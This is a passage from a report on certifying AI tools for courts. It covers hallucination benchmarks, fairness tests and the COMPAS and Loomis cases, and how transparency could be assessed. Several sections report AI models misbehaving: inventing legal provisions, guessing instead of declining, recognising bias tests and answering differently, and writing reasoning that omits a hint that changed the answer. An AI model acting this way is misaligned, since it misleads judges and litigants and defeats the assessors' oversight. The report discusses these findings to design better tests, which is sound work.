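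Ho and Martin report more recent results, which are still poor for the specialised products. Westlaw's AI tool for legal surveys was asked to find every federal crime in the US Code, and found fewer than half as many provisions as Google's general research agent, Gemini Deep Research. It also invented 121 provisions. On state unemployment insurance laws, the Westlaw and Lexis tools scored 4% to 39% lower on the F-measure than standard models with document search.

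In August 2026 Ho and Martin asked Westlaw's tool to compare several states' laws on public access to government meetings. For Pennsylvania it analysed a municipal pension law, for Texas it used parts of the Election Code, and for Tennessee it gave no answer. Claude Fable 5, a general model from Anthropic, was substantially better on at least seven of ten states, but it missed Tennessee's penalties.

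These were demanding searches for complete lists, and one was a single query, so they are weak evidence of how often the products fail on ordinary questions. Ho and Martin's group also makes its own research tool. Still, the results show that a court should not assume a product built for lawyers is more accurate than a general one.

General models now do well on short legal problems. Ho and Martin report a best score of nearly 89% on LegalBench, a collection of 162 legal reasoning tasks. In a blinded study, contract law professors preferred AI answers to those of fellow professors in about 75% of comparisons, though a preference for an answer does not prove that it is correct. They rated 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful, compared with nearly 40% of one professor's. These results are a reason to test people on the same cases as the tool.

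The newest tests of drafting use longer assignments. In May 2026 Harvey, a company that sells AI to lawyers, released its Legal Agent Benchmark. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) reports that it has more than 1,200 tasks in 24 practice areas and more than 75,000 criteria written by experts. Two outside companies run versions of it. Vals AI uses tasks that Harvey has not published and gives the agent six tools for reading, searching and editing files. Artificial Analysis uses 120 private tasks, and its *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) defines the main score as the share of tasks in which the work meets every criterion.

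This all-or-nothing score is much stricter than an average. The full benchmark has about 62 criteria per task, so an agent that met each with 99% probability, independently of the others, would meet all of them on only about 54% of tasks. In Harvey's studies, invented content strongly affected which work legal professionals preferred. According to Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, the current version therefore compares each piece of work with the source documents and gives no credit to work that contains a material invention, even if it meets every other criterion.

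GDP.pdf, a similar test, covers 100 long professional documents with 4,592 pages in total, including tables, footnotes and exclusions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met every criterion on 33.2% of tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so on 26.2%. Newer models have since appeared, and the documents are not court files, but these low scores still matter for a ministry that wants summaries of long case files.

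The Harvey tests are good models for a certifier's own test but could not replace it. A company that sells legal AI wrote the tasks, which cover lawyers' work such as mergers, tax and litigation. The 120 tasks are spread over 24 areas, an average of five per area, and a tool with an error rate of 45% could still get all five right.

### How often models guess

A drafting tool will sometimes fail to find the law it needs, and its base model partly determines whether the tool reports the failure or makes something up. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* explains that most leaderboards count only correct answers, so a model that guesses scores higher than one that expresses uncertainty.

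Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed a test to measure this. The questions cover six fields, including law, and have short, exact answers. One asks which Privy Council case of 2020 dealt with remoteness of damage in contract. Models get no documents or search tools, and their instructions are to answer only if confident. Another AI model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is then:

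incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it did not get right, not that half its answers were wrong. The current version has 3,000 questions, each asked once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November figures from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

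| Model and effort setting | Published in 2026 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum) | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (maximum) | November | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra (maximum) | October | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | October | 4% |

Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of all questions correctly, so its 11% amounts to about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. The published scores for Claude Opus 5.5 imply about 65 correct answers and 17 wrong ones, over three times as many wrong answers as Carbon. By Bonardi and Branting's reasoning, Carbon is the better choice here if a wrong answer does more than about 60% as much harm as a correct one does good, and in court the harm is usually far greater than that.

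These figures do not predict how often a court tool will be wrong, because a court tool can search for the law and the test does not allow searching. They are more useful as a warning that an update can improve a model overall and still make it worse in some respects. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the company's general index but guessed more often. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol also improved on the general index, but it lost 14 points on a test of questions about software because it was more likely to omit key facts.

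### What a certificate should publish

For each task, a certificate should give at least the following evidence:

- where the test cases came from, how the assessor chose them, how many there were of each important kind, and whether the model could have seen them or their outcomes
- the numbers of correct, wrong and declined cases, so that a tool cannot look accurate by guessing or by refusing everything difficult
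- a separate count of each serious kind of error, with its 95% upper limit and the maximum that the assessor set in advance
- the number of attempts, who graded the results, and how often two graders agreed
- the results of court staff who did a sample of the same cases without the tool
- some real examples of the errors

For a tool that drafts cost orders, the central part might read: "We tested the tool on 600 files from 2026, drawn at random from four courts, before any judgment was published. The tool drafted 580 orders and declined 20. Two drafts cited a provision that does not exist (upper limit 1.1%), nine misdescribed a real provision (2.7%), and none confused the winner with the loser (0.5%). This was the first attempt." This statement is short enough to print on the certificate. Examples of the errors could go in an appendix. Judges may find them more useful than the percentages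 because they show what to look for in a draft.

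## Preventing bias: which differences between groups count

An AI tool can have a low average error rate and still perform poorly for one group of people. A transcription tool that gets 2% of words wrong overall may get 11% wrong for the one witness in ten who speaks a dialect. An assessor therefore has to compare groups, and someone has to decide what should be equal between them.

### Three tests of fairness

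A tool has equal error rates if it makes each kind of mistake equally often in every group. A tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend can err by flagging someone who does not reoffend (a false alarm) or by failing to flag someone who does (a miss). The false alarm rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.

A tool has equal predictive value if a flag is equally likely to be correct in every group. If 60% of flagged men reoffend, 60% of flagged women should too. Otherwise a judge who treats all flags alike will be too harsh on one group.

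In a swap test, the assessor changes only a protected trait, such as sex or ethnic origin, or a stand-in for it, such as a surname or a postcode. The output should stay the same.

A tool can pass the swap test but fail on error rates. If a program doesn't use a defendant's ethnic origin, changing the recorded origin won't change the score. But if the program relies on previous arrests, and the police arrest one group more readily, most of its false alarms may still involve members of that group.

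### Why equal error rates and equal predictive value conflict

Take two invented groups of 1,000 people, with different base rates, meaning different shares who reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 300 of 500 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 300 of 500 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| Non-reoffenders the tool flags | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

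The tool flags the same share of reoffenders in each group, and its flags are equally reliable for both. But a person who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

The developer can shift this inequality to another measure but cannot remove it. If the developer lowers the false alarm rate in group A to 17% while keeping flags equally reliable in both groups, the tool can catch only 129 of group A's 500 reoffenders. If the tool instead keeps catching 60% of reoffenders and has a 40% false alarm rate in both groups, it will flag 280 non-reoffenders in group B. Only 39% of the people flagged in that group will then reoffend, compared with 60% in group A.

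Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula. Let *p* be the base rate, *v* the predictive value and *c* the share of reoffenders the tool catches. Then:

false alarm rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*

This gives 1 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 40% for group A and 3/7 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 17% for group B. If *v* and *c* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the false alarm rates must also differ.

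Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores expressed as probabilities. They considered three conditions: each score means the same thing in both groups, reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and non-reoffenders do too. A tool can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. A tool that nearly meets them must be close to one of these two cases. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to human judges.

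Nobody can predict reoffending perfectly, but a transcription tool can come close to the theorem's exception for perfect prediction, with nearly perfect transcripts for every group. A supplier therefore can't use the theorem to excuse poor transcripts of dialect speakers. The conflict is more likely to affect a tool that flags new claims as probably inadmissible. If people without lawyers file more inadmissible claims than people with lawyers, flags that are equally reliable for both groups will tend to fall on a larger share of the valid claims from people without lawyers.

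### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, partly from answers to a questionnaire. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published a study of whether the scores were biased. The formula was a trade secret, but ProPublica needed only the scores and data on whether the defendants reoffended.

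ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters used a public records request to get the scores of everyone assessed in 2013 and 2014, then matched them with criminal records by name and date of birth. They based the error rates on what 7,214 people did over two years. They counted a score of 5 or more as higher risk, and a new offence that led to a jail booking as reoffending, apart from minor matters such as traffic tickets.

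| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk score (false alarms) | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended, but had a low score (misses) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the false alarms and misses that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, pointed in reply to the last row, where a higher-risk score meant roughly the same for both races. Other critics checked each score separately and found that each one corresponded to about the same rate of reoffending for both races. ProPublica answered that this was how Northpointe's customers, mainly judges, saw the scores, and that defendants whom the program had wrongly classed as future criminals saw them very differently.

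Both sides calculated correctly. Chouldechova showed that when 51% of one group and 39% of the other reoffend, a score with equal predictive value for both groups must have unequal error rates. She also found a significant imbalance at the higher cut-off that some critics of ProPublica preferred.

However, the difference in base rates doesn't explain the whole gap in false alarm rates. Suppose COMPAS had kept its overall predictive value of 61% in both groups and caught the same 63% of reoffenders in each. The formula then gives false alarm rates of about 42% and 26%, a gap of 16 points. The real gap was 21 points, so on this assumption the base rates explain most of it.

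The base rates are doubtful. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its data, which raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affected the predictive values, which Northpointe's side relied on, but had little effect on the false alarms and misses. The data also record arrests, so if the police are quicker to arrest black people for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and no recount can correct that.

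Whether the gap in false alarms is unjust depends on how a court uses the scores. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives people with high scores a longer penalty. If that means twelve months instead of six, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants serve on average 1.3 months more than white defendants (six months times the 21-point gap). But some programmes use risk scores to decide who gets help. A false alarm then leads to unneeded help, and the people with most reason to complain are those the tool wrongly rated as low risk. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and an assessor who knows only the error rates cannot tell which kind of error matters more.

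ProPublica's figures for women got less attention than those for race, but they show a clearer failure. Among people with high scores, 61.2% of men but only 47.5% of women reoffended within two years. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use. A certificate of "equal predictive value" would therefore have been roughly true for race but false for sex.

### Removing sensitive details

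The obvious way to prevent discrimination is to withhold sensitive information from the tool. Quiniou's certification plan would withhold home addresses, incomes, family situation and, for companies, registered capital. People could also use a form to request further removals. He allowed an exception for publicly controlled systems that process data on criminal convictions, if an impact assessment explained the safeguards and an AI officer was in place.

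This would stop some crude forms of discrimination, such as a tool learning to propose lower damages for poor districts. But several of these details are legally relevant. A tool that calculates child maintenance needs the parents' income, and one that summarises a custody dispute can hardly omit the family situation. Quiniou himself notes that a person's health may reduce their responsibility for an offence. He also acknowledges that removing sensitive data may create biases, though he thinks this may be preferable or necessary.

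Removal is also less thorough than it looks, because other details in a case file can reveal the same information. Quiniou gives the examples of a surname that suggests someone's origin and an address that suggests their income. Language models pick up much subtler clues. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical study that reviews earlier audits, cites evidence that models make racist decisions based on dialect alone and that the text of a résumé reveals demographic identity even without identifying details. Witness statements and handwritten letters to a court probably reveal at least as much.

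The worst effect of removing data on group membership is that an assessor can no longer compare the groups' false alarm rates. A court that deletes ethnic origin from all its records may still have a biased tool, but it can no longer find out. ProPublica could make its comparison only because the sheriff's office had recorded each defendant's race.

CEPEJ's guidelines on generative AI require systematic monitoring for bias across all protected characteristics, but also suggest that courts pseudonymise personal data before it reaches the system. Courts can do both if the tool processes files without the sensitive data. An assessor with a legal duty of confidentiality would hold a separate list of group memberships, link it to the results, and publish only totals. This needs a legal basis. Quiniou notes that European data protection law allows the processing of sensitive data for reasons of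 substantial public interest if legislation provides for it, with suitable safeguards. Courts don't record some traits, such as sexual orientation, so the only realistic sources of data on these are volunteers or invented cases.

### What a swap test detects

Quiniou's other check for discrimination was a swap test, which changes one detail in a file and compares the results. It needs no sensitive data about real people, and it can show that the changed detail alone affected the result. It is the most useful of the three checks for a drafting tool, because often no later event, such as a new arrest, shows whether a draft was right.

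The assessor must first decide whether changing a particular detail about a party should change the outcome. For example, a party's income should affect a maintenance award, but their surname should never affect a costs order.

The assessor also has to allow for chance, because a language model may produce different drafts from the same file. Suppose a tool proposes a different sum in 40 of 300 files after the assessor replaces a local surname with a foreign one. This is weak evidence of bias if rerunning the original files also changes about 40 sums. The direction of the changes is more informative. If the sum got worse for the person with the foreign name in 30 of the 40 files and better in 10, bias is the likely explanation, because chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about once in 450 tests.

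A swap test can't detect problems caused by features that the assessor never varies. If the tool does badly on scanned handwriting, and elderly litigants write by hand more often, changing the litigant's age in a typed file won't reveal that problem.

### Foreign place names and dialects

The 2024 pilot of CEPEJ's questionnaire identified two biases in ordinary court software. Both were errors that affected some groups more than others, rather than judgments about people. The French Cour de cassation found that its system replaced foreign place names less reliably than French ones before publication. Quiniou reports that this could have discriminated against people living abroad, whose identities were more likely to be revealed. Engineers, magistrates and annotators corrected the bias by making the model rely more on the document's structure and less on what a typical address looks like.

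In Estonia, the respondent for the system that transcribes court hearings reported that the software might understand some dialects less well because the training recordings did not represent them properly. The developers had reduced the problem with richer data. There was no bias audit, so the weakness became known only because someone familiar with the system was willing to mention it.

The pilot report gives no figures for either bias, before or after the repair. An assessor could produce them fairly easily. For the French system, the assessor could replace the French town names in the judgments with foreign ones and count how many the system misses. For the Estonian system, speakers of different dialects could read the same testimony aloud in a real courtroom.

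Comparing two groups takes many more examples than checking one error rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 1% and a 2% miss rate, the assessor needs about 2,300 place names of each kind. With a hundred of each, the test would reliably detect only a difference as large as 5% versus 17%. A test that finds no bias may therefore just have been too small to detect it. Italy's auditors reported no bias in their case-sorting system, but the pilot report doesn't give the smallest bias they could have detected.

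### Studies of language models on legal tasks

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest swap test on legal material. The researchers took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age or whether the trial was broadcast, which produced 177,100 versions of the facts. They then asked 16 language models to sentence the defendant. They left out combinations in which the detail is legally relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

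Changing a detail altered the sentence in more than 15% of documents on average. To separate bias from noise, the researchers tested whether each detail consistently raised or lowered sentences, then whether a model had more such details than chance would explain. With 96 comparisons at a 10% significance level, about ten would look significant by chance. With randomness set to zero, 14 of 15 models had significantly more than that. Where sex had an effect, the models were generally more lenient towards women, and where household registration had an effect, they tended to be harsher on people from rural areas. Earlier research had found both patterns in real courts.

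The models that came closest to the real sentences were also more biased, which suggests that they had learned the courts' biases along with their sentencing patterns. A ministry that chose the tool that best reproduced past judgments might therefore choose a more biased one. But all these models were poor at sentencing, with an average error of more than five years. Most were small or medium-sized and did not reason step by step, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

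Few courts would ask a chatbot to choose a sentence. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean benchmark, covers more realistic support work: summarising judgments, finding precedents, extracting legal issues and analysing evidence. In its bias items, a model judges whether a statement about a case is true, then judges it again after the tester changes a party's sex, nationality, region or social position. Of the 13 models tested, GPT-5.4 scored highest on these items, with 0.845 out of 1. The top four models scored lowest when the party's sex was changed. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.533 on noticing omissions, so missing information may be a bigger problem than bias for this kind of work. However, the bias items came from just 28 source items, and under the benchmark's strict scoring a model fails if it gives the same wrong answer to both versions, even though it has treated the parties alike.

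In *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026), Harašta, Vašina and colleagues gave four small or older models a divorce case under Czech law and asked how the parents should divide their time with the children. In each run one parent had a problem, such as alcohol abuse or violence towards the other parent. The parents were called Adam and Eve in one version and Parent1 and Parent2 in the other. On average across the models, Eve got more time than Adam for eight of the nine problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the most extreme results. When Eve was the violent parent, it gave her 68% of the time on average, compared with 30% for Parent2 in the same position.

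There are reasons to be cautious about this apparently dramatic bias. Eve had taken parental leave and earned less than Adam, so the two differ in more than gender. Comparing Eve with Parent2 is better, although the parental leave may have led the models to treat Parent2 as a woman. It is also strange that a model would give a violent mother two-thirds of the parenting time. It may sometimes have attached the percentages to the wrong parent, which is hard to check because the researchers generally did not keep the full answers. They describe their results as preliminary and did no significance tests.

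The most careful recent study found almost no differences between groups, though it did not cover law. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five newer models 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and medical emergencies, varying only the person's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference between groups after correction for the number of comparisons. To test their method, they also planted artificial disparities in some of the data. The method reliably detected large disparities, but not ones as small as those in dispute.

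Their results show a weakness in the standard swap test. When the models had to rank identical applications under different names, they gave every candidate the same rank. Asked afterwards, they described the exercise as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked candidates equally when only a hobby differed, so the equal ranks do not prove that they were hiding a preference. But ranking identical applications does not show how the models would rank real ones, which always differ. When the researchers disguised the test by varying the quality of the applications, the models volunteered that it was about bias only 2% of the time. In that version, a candidate's place on the list mattered about as much as any demographic difference.

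An assessor of court tools could copy three parts of this design. The assessor should spread the changed files among ordinary ones, so that the tool never receives two copies side by side, and should plant a known bias to check that the test can detect it. The test should also use the tool exactly as judges do, since Vohra and Ravikiran warn that a model cleared in one format is not certified for another.

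### What a certificate can say about bias

A useful statement about bias gives the measure, the groups, the size of the gap and who chose them, because an assessor cannot establish that a tool is "free from bias". The right measure depends on the tool.

| Tool | Difference to measure | Groups to include |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Errors in negations, numbers and names | Speakers of each main dialect and common foreign accents |
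| Anonymisation | Judgments in which at least one identifying detail remains | People with local and foreign names and addresses |
| Sorting of claims | Valid claims that the tool marks as inadmissible | People with and without a lawyer |
| Drafting | Changes in the outcome or sum after a swap | Parties of different sex, origin and social position |
| Risk scores | False alarms, misses and predictive value | At least sex and ethnic origin |

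For a transcription tool, the statement might read: "We tested 1,500 passages from speakers of the standard language and 1,500 from speakers of the main regional dialect. The tool got a negation, number or name wrong in 18 of the standard-language passages (1.2%) and 42 of the dialect passages (2.8%). The gap is 1.6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.6 to 2.6. The judicial council had set a limit of 3 points." This tool passes, but its error rate for dialect speakers is more than double its rate for standard-language speakers, so the certificate should print both rates and not just the gap.

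The supplier should not choose the measure, because it will prefer one that its product passes. Northpointe could have obtained an accurate certificate for equal predictive value between races in the same year that ProPublica published the false alarm rates of Northpointe's tool. CEPEJ's guidelines leave the choice open. They suggest training models towards either demographic parity (similar flag rates in each group) or equalised odds (similar error rates). In the invented example, the tool flags 500 people in group A and 300 in group B, so demographic parity would require 200 fewer flags in group A, 200 more in group B, or a mix of the two. A tool with equal error rates would still flag more people in group A, unless its flags were no better than chance.

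The choice is about who should bear the mistakes, so it belongs to the legislature or, within the law, to a body of judges that has heard from the people affected. The assessor can make the choice easier to challenge by publishing the four counts behind every measure for each group: how many flagged people reoffended, how many flagged people did not, and the same two counts for unflagged people. Because ProPublica released its data, Chouldechova could test a different definition of fairness on the same defendants, and someone could find the mistake in the reoffending rate three years later.

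## Transparency: what must be disclosed, and to whom

A supplier or a court can call a tool transparent on the strength of five quite different disclosures, and each helps a different person.

| What is disclosed | Who needs it most | Example for a tool that drafts cost orders | What it allows them to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The use of AI in this case | Litigant | "A program drafted paragraphs 4 to 9" | Ask questions and look for errors |
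| The tool's purpose and known failures | Judge, and the public in a shorter form | "Not tested on cases with more than two parties" | Decide when to use it and what to check |
| How it reached this output | Litigant and judge | Which invoices it counted and which rule it applied | Dispute a particular step |
| Records of use | Appeal court | The version, the input files, the draft and the judge's changes | Reconstruct what happened |
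| Code, model and data | Assessor | The standing instructions, the statute collection and a way to run new files | Test the tool |

Notice to the litigant has to come first, because someone who does not know that AI drafted an order has no reason to ask for anything else. Under Brazil's rules, the judge decides whether to give this notice. The EU AI Act is stricter about high-risk tools. Article 26 requires the deployer to tell people when it uses such a tool to make or help make decisions about them, and Article 86 lets people ask what part the tool played. But if every order just ended with the line "this court uses AI", no one could tell from it which paragraphs to check.

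An appeal court needs records detailed enough to show what the judge saw. In his certification plan for CEPEJ, Quiniou suggested giving each certified system a unique signature, so that its actions would leave a readable trace. He thought this was crucial for tools that combine components from several developers, since otherwise nobody may know whose component caused an error.

*AI and Transparency in Judicial Decision Making* (Dancy and Zalnieriute, 2026), which draws on interviews with judges and lawyers, distinguishes what information judges must communicate from what information they can access. A judge may owe a defendant an explanation that neither of them can obtain, as happened in Wisconsin.

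### The Loomis case

Prosecutors charged Eric Loomis as the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, the risk assessment program that ProPublica later accused of racial bias. He scored high on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk scores. The sentences totaled eleven years, six of them in initial confinement.

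The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) describes what Loomis could inspect of COMPAS, the risk assessment program used in his sentencing. He had his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers, such as how often the police had arrested him (12 times). He could not see how COMPAS weighted the answers, because its developer, Northpointe, treated this as a trade secret. His expert testified that the sentencing court did not know whether the program compared him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis thought COMPAS counted his sex as a risk factor, while the state thought it only compared men with other men.

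Loomis argued that this violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida*, a 1977 case in which a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on a report that the defence had not seen in full. The Wisconsin court replied that Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as his judge, and could correct the answers and dispute the scores.

Loomis complained that nobody in the courtroom could check the calculation. The fact that the judge did not know the formula either is a good reply to a complaint about unequal access, but not to this one. It did not make the score any more accurate. The right to correct the answers is still useful, since a wrong number of arrests could produce a wrong score under any formula.

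Instead of ordering disclosure, the court limited what judges may do with the scores. They may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the scores may not be the determining factor in whether someone can safely live under supervision in the community. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every sentencing report with a COMPAS assessment must warn them of five things:

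- Northpointe has kept the weighting of the factors secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- The program uses a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Northpointe developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

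These warnings describe the tool's purpose and failures for the judge, and the court wanted them kept up to date. But they contain no numbers, so a judge who reads that studies have "raised questions" about race cannot tell whether to treat a score of 8 as a 7 or a 5. ProPublica had published error rates for the tool seven weeks earlier, and the court cited them but said it was in no position to evaluate the research.

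Loomis lost because the court found that the score had not determined his sentence. The sentencing judge had said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. That may be true, but an appeal court has no way to test it. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote in a concurrence that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. It is hard to imagine a record that would show which a judge had done.

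Justice Abrahamson's concurrence is more useful for anyone designing a certificate. She wrote that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers, yet they refused a brief from Northpointe on the subject. She wanted sentencing judges to discuss the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses on the record, partly to give appeal courts something meaningful to review.

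### Whether a confidential inspection would have helped

If an independent assessor had examined COMPAS in confidence and published the conclusions, one line would have settled the dispute about how it used sex. The assessor could also have named the comparison group and checked whether the scores predicted reoffending in Wisconsin. Evidence from elsewhere was mixed. A 2007 study for California's prison department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending by the state's inmates. A 2010 study for the department found that the general score met the conventional standard for accuracy but the violence score did not.

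So an inspection would have dealt with much of the complaint about accuracy, but it would not have given Loomis a chance to respond to his own score. If COMPAS put great weight on something that had an innocent explanation, he was the person most likely to know it, but he could not know that it mattered.

A court could let the defence rerun the score with one answer changed. If reducing the arrests from 12 to 8 lowered the score from 9 to 6, the defence would know what to contest. Enough reruns might reveal the formula, so the court could limit their number, or let a defence expert see the formula under a duty of confidentiality. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that a process that generates AI output in support of a judicial decision must be open to challenge, but also asks how to stop parties who understand AI from gaining an unfair advantage. Because experts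 cost money, one answer would be to fund the defence's expert publicly.

Loomis also objected that COMPAS describes groups, while he was entitled to an individual sentence. Inspection could not have resolved this objection, but a properly worded certificate might have helped him, because it would have covered decisions about treatment and supervision and excluded sentencing.

The secrecy may also have protected very little. Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. A formula that short would fit on the sentencing report, where Loomis could have checked it.

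### What source code reveals

Access to source code was the only criterion Quiniou listed under transparency. For private products, he would accept confidential disclosure to the certifying committee or to the AI officer, possibly after the company had approved the person given access. He argued that software built by public authorities themselves should be open source, just as citizens can read legal texts, and that states should apply the same condition when choosing a supplier's product.

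The confidential route needs tighter rules. The provider appoints the AI officer, so giving the officer the code hardly counts as outside disclosure. Letting the provider approve the inspector makes sense if it keeps out a competitor's consultant, but the provider could also use that right to reject anyone known for finding faults.

The open-source condition is reasonable for software that a ministry's own staff write. The Cour de cassation's anonymisation system, which uses a public research model, shows that a court can build a serious tool without a closed model. The condition is drastic for purchased tools, because many drafting tools run on a rented model that their suppliers do not own and so cannot publish. Demanding the full code could also keep the most advanced suppliers out of a voluntary scheme, as Quiniou feared, though he thought compulsory access was feasible if assessors protected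 trade secrets.

Requiring the code is worth losing those suppliers only if an assessor would learn enough from it. With a rule-based program, an assessor can read the code and see exactly what the program will do, such as flag every appeal filed more than 30 days after a decision.

The code of a learned model consists mostly of instructions for multiplying the input by stored numbers, called weights, which are set by training. A large language model has billions of them. Two models with identical code can produce different sums of money for the same case because their weights differ. An assessor who also has the weights can run and test the model, but cannot tell from the weights why it selected one precedent over another. Quiniou acknowledged that code alone cannot fully explain some types of AI, but he offered no other criterion for transparency.

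Some of the code around a rented model is still worth reading. It shows the standing instructions (perhaps "prefer decisions of the supreme court"), the order in which search results reach the model, what the log keeps, and whether the parties' surnames enter the model. A supplier reveals much less by showing these parts than by handing over everything. An earlier Council of Europe study, which Quiniou quotes, suggested a similar compromise in which companies would disclose which variables an algorithm uses, what it is meant to achieve, what data it was trained on, and the average and spread of its results. This disclosure would have answered several of the questions Loomis's expert raised about COMPAS.

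Buyers should ask for such access before the purchase. *Enabling contestation*, a dissertation on the right to an explanation of judicial AI, warns that trade secrets and security concerns could block explanations, and argues that judiciaries should take technical and organisational measures while a tool is still in development. Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS for the whole state in 2012, but Loomis encountered the trade secret only after a judge had used his score.

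### Plausible and faithful explanations

Suppose a tool proposes cutting the winning party's costs by 30% and gives as its reason that the lawyers billed too many hours. The invoices may well support this, yet the tool might have proposed no cut for a party with a different name. An explanation is plausible if it would convince a reader, and faithful if it identifies what caused the output. A judge can assess plausibility by reading the explanation, but has to experiment with the tool to assess faithfulness.

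Quiniou mentions one kind of experiment, called LIME, which varies parts of the input many times, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results close to the case in question. This works reasonably well for a risk score, where it can show that the number of arrests raised the score. It is less suited to a ten-page draft, which has no single number to track. Quiniou also cites researchers who worry about explanations that are "more persuasive than transparent".

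Language models can write out their reasoning, but it may omit something that influenced the answer. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. In cases where the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's mentioned it 39% of the time.

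Both models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current tools, but an assessor could use the same method. For example, the assessor could take 200 case files and add to each a clerk's note suggesting a sum, which the tool is supposed to ignore. The assessor would compare the resulting drafts with those from the original files, and rerun the original files to see how often the sum changes by chance. If the note changed the sum in 60 files and only 15 of those drafts mentioned it, the explanations omitted a real influence in three quarters of those cases.

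A fair objection is that nobody asks this of human judges. The law requires a judge to give reasons that justify the decision, and a reader can check whether a statute supports a costs order without knowing what the judge was thinking. Similarly, if the law allows only one answer and a draft proves it, the tool's actual process hardly matters. But the law often allows a range, as it does for sentences, damages and costs, and a language model can write respectable reasons for a figure at either end. Faithfulness matters most for these decisions, because good reasons do not show that the choice was unbiased.

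Quiniou describes three possibilities when a tool proposes detention: the judge cannot explain the proposal, finds only an irrelevant or insufficient criterion behind it, or can explain it clearly. In the first two cases, he warns, judges must take great care not to look for other reasoning that leads to the same result. The Wisconsin court's requirement of independent reasons could encourage them to do so, because a judge who has already seen a high score can usually find something in the file that supports it. Quiniou proposes telling both the judge and the defendant when a report is not explainable. This takes little effort and is easy to verify, and it at least prevents anyone from mistaking a fluent justification for an account of how the system works.

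### Explanations and appeals

Another reason for courts to explain AI is that people take losing better when it is explained. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine receiving an unfavourable court decision made with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of 10 November 2026, gives the results on seven-point scales.

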